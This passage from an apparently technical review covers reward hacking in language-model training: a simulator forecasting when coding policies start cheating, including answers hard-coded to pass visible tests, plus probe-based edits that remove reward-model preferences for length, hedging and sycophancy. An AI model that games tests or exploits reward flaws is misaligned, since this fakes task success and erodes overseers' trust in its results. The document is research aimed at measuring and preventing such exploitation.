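For each coding problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities that the policy solves it, cheats, or does something else. At every simulated step, it samples solutions from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities for all problems using rules learned from real training runs. Under these rules, for example, rewarding a cheat on one problem makes cheating on others more likely. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to forecast the results of eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter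 model, none of which they had used to fit it.

| Basis of the forecast | Error in the median starting step | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulator predicted the starting step better than even real runs of the same recipe did, because that step varies so much between seeds that the median of five runs is noisy.

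The same experiments provide some of the best evidence that measuring the starting policy is not enough to predict exploitation. Deng and colleagues found that a policy that cheated more often before training could take substantially longer to reach the halfway mark than one that cheated less. The same policy reached it at very different times when they changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of solutions sampled per problem. Four problem orders chosen with the simulator's help delayed the halfway mark by 96.6 percent on average compared with four standard ones. In an environment that showed the model some example tests, faulty solutions that happened to pass were fairly common at first and answers hard-coded for those tests were much rarer, but the hard-coded answers eventually became dominant.

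This seems to conflict with the forest stories, where ranking the words by starting frequency gave nearly the right order. But Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word, while Deng and colleagues also varied the policy and the training recipe. Frequency may therefore be useful for comparing features within one planned run but not for comparing different runs. The simulator also needs earlier runs in which the policy learned the same exploit, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has seen.

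### Effect, frequency and covariance

The covariance rule brings these results together. Suppose a feature appears in a share p of the policy's responses to a prompt. Let b be the points that the feature itself adds to the score, and m the average difference in the rest of the score between responses with the feature and those without it. The covariance between the feature and the score is then

p(1 − p)(b + m).

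Under the rule, this is the rate at which the feature spreads as optimisation gets stronger. Each of the three quantities needs a separate measurement. Counterfactual rewrites estimate b, the feature's frequency in the policy's samples gives p, and the difference in average score between responses with and without the feature gives b + m.

| Invented example | p | b | m | Initial rate of spread |
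|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common feature, unrelated to quality | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Equally common, but mostly in weak responses | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.021 |
| Rare feature, unrelated to quality | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Common, unrewarded, but found in strong responses | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.042 |

The second row resembles self-praise in the rubric experiments, and the third resembles "Tuesday". The fourth is why b is not enough on its own. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12, although neither word was rewarded. Stories that mentioned a weekday tended to be adventures, which used those words more often. Adding "iron" to a story would not have changed its score.

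The forest stories also provide a rough check of the rule. If b + m stays constant, the log of the odds p / (1 − p) rises at a constant rate, so the number of steps a word takes to reach half of the stories should be proportional to how far its log-odds must rise. The log-odds must rise by 2.5 for "forgotten" and 4.1 for "midnight", a ratio of 0.6, which matches the ratio of their times, 11 and 18 steps. At the same rate, "copper" should have taken about 25 steps and "Tuesday" about 28, but they took 45 and more than 100. Each of these words is initially so rare that most batches of 128 stories don't contain it, so many training steps have no example to reinforce. The forecast therefore works for features that the policy already produces regularly, but is too early for rarer ones.

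This calculation doesn't use the total size of the residual reward, so a small residual that includes a common habit can lead to more exploitation than a large one made up of features that the policy never varies. To forecast exploitation, developers need to measure the individual features in the residual on their own policy's samples.

Those measurements also go out of date during training. As a feature spreads, p rises, and m can change sign once the policy can no longer improve on the task, as in the runs where the visible score could not rise. OpenAI's goblins spread into responses that the Nerdy reward never scored, and then into the training data of a later model. A covariance measured under the Nerdy instructions could not have predicted them there. Developers can repeat the counts on fresh samples during training, including samples from prompts the reward does not apply to.

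## What happens when one feature is removed from the reward

A developer who knows that a reward model favours long or overconfident answers may want to remove that preference and keep the rest of the score. The developer could retrain the model on different data or subtract a penalty from the score. Fein and colleagues instead edit the network's internal representation, using a method simple enough to work through by hand.

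### Subtracting a direction

The method starts from pairs of texts that differ in the unwanted feature and in as little else as possible. For length, each pair has a padded and a concise correct solution to the same maths problem. For hedging, each pair has a hedged and a direct version of the same answer. The researchers average h, the last-token representation that feeds the readout, separately for the texts with the feature and those without it. They subtract one average from the other and scale the difference to length 1, which gives a direction p called a difference-of-means probe.

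Null-space projection then removes the part of each new response's h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

Setting α to 1 removes all of this part, and a smaller α removes only some of it. To remove several features at once, the researchers first make the probes perpendicular to each other to avoid subtracting any overlap twice.

Suppose h has two entries, the first tracking correctness and the second length, and the readout is w = (2, 1). A short correct answer with h = (1, 0) scores 2, while a long wrong one with h = (0, 3) scores 3. If the long and short training examples average (1, 3) and (1, 0), their difference is (0, 3), which normalizes to p = (0, 1). Projecting out p sets the second entry of h to zero, so the correct answer still scores 2 and the wrong one now scores 0.

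When the readout is linear, projecting every h has the same effect as changing the weights to

w′ = w − α(w·p)p,

which is (2, 0) in this example. The formula also shows the danger of badly matched pairs. If the long examples were also more often correct, the difference might be (1.5, 2), making p (0.6, 0.8) and w′ (0.8, −0.6). The edit would then cut the weight on correctness by more than half and turn the preference for length into a penalty. A short wrong answer at (0, 0) would score 0, and a long correct one at (1, 3) would score −1.

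### Effects on length, hedging and position

The main test for length used the GSM8K comparison from the earlier length tests. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one, before and after the edit.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
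| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The same formula removed DeBERTa's preference for length and reduced the newer models' penalty for it, because w·p is positive for DeBERTa and negative for the newer models. After the edit, DeBERTa scored slightly below chance on both kinds of solution, since the edit can't give it mathematical ability. The Skywork Llama model improved by only 2 points, which could be noise.

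For hedging, the edit reduced the average penalty on a hedged correct answer from 22.6 percentage points to about zero. On MMLU, the Skywork Llama model had almost always preferred the direct version of a correct answer. After the edit, it preferred the direct version 65.4 percent of the time when it could identify the answer and 33.7 percent when it could not.

The right removal strength depends on the model. In the test with "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels, full removal raised the correlation between preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork Qwen model. For the Skywork Llama model, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it at 0.35. With α at 1.5, the correlation was below 0.06 for every model.

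Position effects mostly remained, except in DeBERTa. On maths questions with options A to D, the edit cut the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points. Among the newer models, the largest reduction on the same test was from 10.8 to 7.9 points.

The edits had little effect on general accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent when the researchers removed length, position or a combination of features, and stayed at 70.1 percent when they removed hedging. Fein and colleagues conclude that accuracy was not significantly worse, but they allowed a margin of 5 points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. Of the four newer models, the AllenAI model lost the most accuracy, falling from 79.8 to 77.9 percent when the researchers removed length.

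Accuracy can also stay almost the same when the size of the scores changes a lot. In one Skywork model, removing hedging from the reward shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2 points, while accuracy moved by 0.1 point. Under a KL penalty, this is similar to quadrupling β, so a policy trained on the edited score would change much less.

### Choosing the best of 64 responses

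Fein and colleagues also tested whether removing length from the reward improves the responses that a reward model selects. They fitted new length probes on 293 AlpacaEval prompts, contrasting the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each. On 512 other prompts, each reward model then selected the response it scored highest out of 64, both with and without length removed. The last column gives the win rate of the edited model's selections against the unedited model's, adjusted for length.

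| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation of score and length | Win rate of the edited model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5% |

The correlation moved towards zero for all five models, but the AllenAI model's choices got worse. It was the only model that had favoured shorter responses on these prompts, so the edit pushed its choices towards longer ones. With only one such model, the link between that preference and the worse choices may be a coincidence.

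Average accuracy on 807 held-out maths problems rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. All of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8 to 36.4 percent. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

The researchers compared their edit with a length correction by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how the score varies with length across all prompts and subtracts that curve. The correction reduced the average correlation between score and length across pooled AlpacaEval prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But within prompts, where best-of-N selects a response, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On the maths problems, the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

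### Why agreement with the user resisted removal

For agreement, the probe contrasted answers that accepted the user's suggestion with answers that named another option. Removing this direction reduced how often the larger Skywork Qwen model followed wrong suggestions on BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. But it also reduced how often correct suggestions helped on questions the model had ranked wrongly without a suggestion, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. On maths questions, the AllenAI model followed wrong suggestions more often after the removal (88.7 percent, up from 75.6), and correct ones helped it much less often (27.6 percent, down from 96.3).

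Fein and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to test whether the network represents agreement with a wrong suggestion differently from agreement with a right one. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for distinguishing padded from concise solutions. No single direction cleanly marks agreement with a mistaken user, so the edit lowers the reward for all agreement, which is also the problem with a flat penalty.

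### Choosing what to remove for each dataset

Developers who use a probe to remove a feature have to choose that feature in advance. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a method for choosing among several prepared edits for each new dataset. The method changes only the readout weights and works in three stages.

1. A sparse autoencoder learns from the differences between chosen and rejected responses in the Skywork data. The researchers reserve one of its features for each named attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, and train that feature on natural differences and on rewrites. A separate term absorbs changes that all rewrites share, so that they don't count towards any one attribute.
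2. For each attribute, the method finds the direction C in which h varies with the attribute's feature, then changes the weights to w − λ(w·C)C / (C·C). It selects the λ that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a set amount.
3. On a new dataset, it ranks the edits by how strongly the score varies with each attribute and how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the top edit or combines several. This stage doesn't need to know which responses people preferred.

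If C is the same direction as p and λ equals α, the second step is identical to null-space projection. The method adds a way to learn the direction, set the strength and choose the attribute.

Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5 to 60.8 percent on the RM-Bench pairs in which the incorrect response has the richer style. Average accuracy also rose by 18.0 points on a set of Chatbot Arena pairs where style conflicts with the human choice, and by 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias. RM-Mistral-7B improved from 20.3 to 56.1 percent on the Arena pairs.

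If a correction improves accuracy on pairs where the incorrect response has the richer style, it may have either removed the reward model's preference for that style or reversed it, and the improvement alone doesn't show which. Shinoda and colleagues show this with Huang and colleagues' length correction. Applied to FsfairX, the correction raised accuracy on these pairs from 49.8 to 80.1 percent, but lowered it from 88.4 to 59.6 percent on pairs where the correct response had the richer style. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent.

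Liu and colleagues also used the edited RM-Mistral-7B for best-of-N sampling and for reinforcement learning with GRPO. The policies were Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the responses. With the edit, both the selected responses and the responses from the trained policies were less verbose and less sycophantic, and their rated quality was similar to that without the edit. This is better evidence than benchmark accuracy because it comes from responses the policies produced under the edited score.

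Shinoda and colleagues used a reward model to label preference pairs, then trained Llama-3-8B directly on them. When they added a simple length penalty to the reward model GRM, the trained model's average response shrank from 2,193 to 1,571 characters. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 37.5 to 44.5 percent, but its ordinary win rate fell from 47.5 to 40.2 percent. Neither win rate measures whether the lost text was useful, so it is unclear whether the penalty helped.

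Their own method targets five style features by replacing the activity of the neurons that track them with its median value. It raised both win rates but barely changed response length, so it can't have removed much of the preference for length. On RewardBench, it slightly lowered accuracy on pairs where the better response had fewer paragraph breaks, even though paragraph breaks were one of the five targeted features. The researchers suspect that the five interventions interfere with one another.

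### The audit set and the policy's own responses

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one spurious feature from the reward can lead a policy to exploit another. They call this effect reward bias substitution. Spurious features correlate with one another and with quality, so changing the reward for one can change them all.

The basic form of removal uses the same regression that measured the named criteria earlier. If feature i has weight gᵢ on the audit set, the edited score is r − gᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is the amount of the feature in a response. Refitting the regression on the audit set then gives feature i a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so a check of that feature on the same set will always pass. But training uses scores on the policy's own answers, where the features may be correlated differently and the weight may not be zero.

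To classify the result, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the edited score with one trained on the original.

| Change in true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| No change | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A proof shows that no score computed only on the audit set can distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the set.

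The proof needs only three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, and the reward model adds up all three. In the audit set the features are uncorrelated, and the developer removes length. If the starting policy's features are normally distributed, removing length changes the average of any other feature by

−Cov(length, feature) / β,

where the covariance is taken over the starting policy's responses. This is the covariance rule again, applied to the part of the score that the developer subtracted. The table shows four starting policies with β = 1.

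| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in their starting policy. They share a reward model, edit and audit set, so they also have the same audit score.

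"Substitution" here means any change in another spurious feature, so the third row counts even though confidence falls. Confidence can rise only if its covariance with length is negative, which could easily happen in practice because hedges add words.

The proof also requires the audit set to differ from the starting policy's responses. If the developer samples the audit set from that policy and knows β, they can estimate both trained policies by weighting each response by exp(r/β), using the original scores for one policy and the edited scores for the other. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

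A second theorem shows that it is enough to measure the true reward and the average of every other spurious feature on both policies' responses. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the theorem is mainly useful as a checklist. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N or a short training run from at least two different starting policies, then reporting length, confidence, sycophancy, correctness and how much the edit changes the spread of the scores. If true reward falls, repeating the test with only part of the correction can show whether the edit was too strong or removed useful information. Even a clean result covers only the measured features.

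### A length penalty in training

To produce substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward was the Skywork Llama model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran four seeds at each λ value (0, 4 and 8), with a β of 0.02.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
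| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change by a statistically significant amount. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes in both. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty worked.

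The experiment is less informative about removing a reward model's own preference for length, because the researchers set the penalty by hand instead of estimating it from the model's scores. In the best-of-64 test, this model's scores correlated with length at only 0.134 within prompts, so length accounted for less than 2 percent of their variance. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens is probably much larger than needed to cancel that preference, so the result may partly reflect a new reward for brevity.

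Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while stated confidence rose by 4. These results fit the definition of harmful substitution, but they don't show how much of the lost accuracy, if any, came from exploiting confidence. The penalty may have reduced accuracy directly, for example by discouraging the policy from working towards an answer before giving it.

Such side effects are hard to predict. For example, a length penalty did not significantly increase sycophancy in the trained policies, although the lengths of sycophantic responses suggested that it might. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and prompt.

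### How the objection applies to published edits

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning and found none with enough evidence to establish success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the survey's own re-evaluation. Another twelve measured an improvement in the policy's responses but did not report how other spurious features changed, which is needed to establish success. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured how confident the policy's responses sounded, even though penalising length can discourage hedging. Most of these methods are therefore unproven rather than shown to have failed.

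The edit by Fein and colleagues is one of the five because of the AllenAI model's results in the best-of-64 test. (Fein and Lamparth are authors of both papers.) The length-adjusted win rate rose for the other four reward models. If that win rate is a fair measure of true reward, the edit neither overcorrected nor caused harmful substitution in those four cases. But nobody measured the confidence or sycophancy of the selected responses, so the edit could still have had side effects. Without those measurements, it is also impossible to tell whether the AllenAI model's results came from overcorrection or substitution.

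The conditions of this test also favoured the edit. Fein and colleagues fitted the probes to the same kind of sampled responses that the reward models would later score, which made the audit set closer to the policy's output. Best-of-64 is a fairly mild form of optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats, and it can't select a response that the policy didn't sample. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from the responses used to fit the probes.

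Lamparth and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues' length correction as a method that passes an audit and then fails under optimisation. This example shows that a correlation pooled across prompts is a poor test for best-of-N. But the problem was already visible in the within-prompt correlation on the same candidates, so an audit using that correlation could have caught it without training a policy.

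The theorem shows that these failures are possible and that an audit set can miss them, but not how often they happen. A more direct test would be to train policies on a reward model's score with and without the probe edit, then compare their confidence, factual accuracy and length. The training runs by Liu and colleagues come closest to this, but their ratings of quality, verbosity and sycophancy might not reveal that a policy had become more confident and less accurate.
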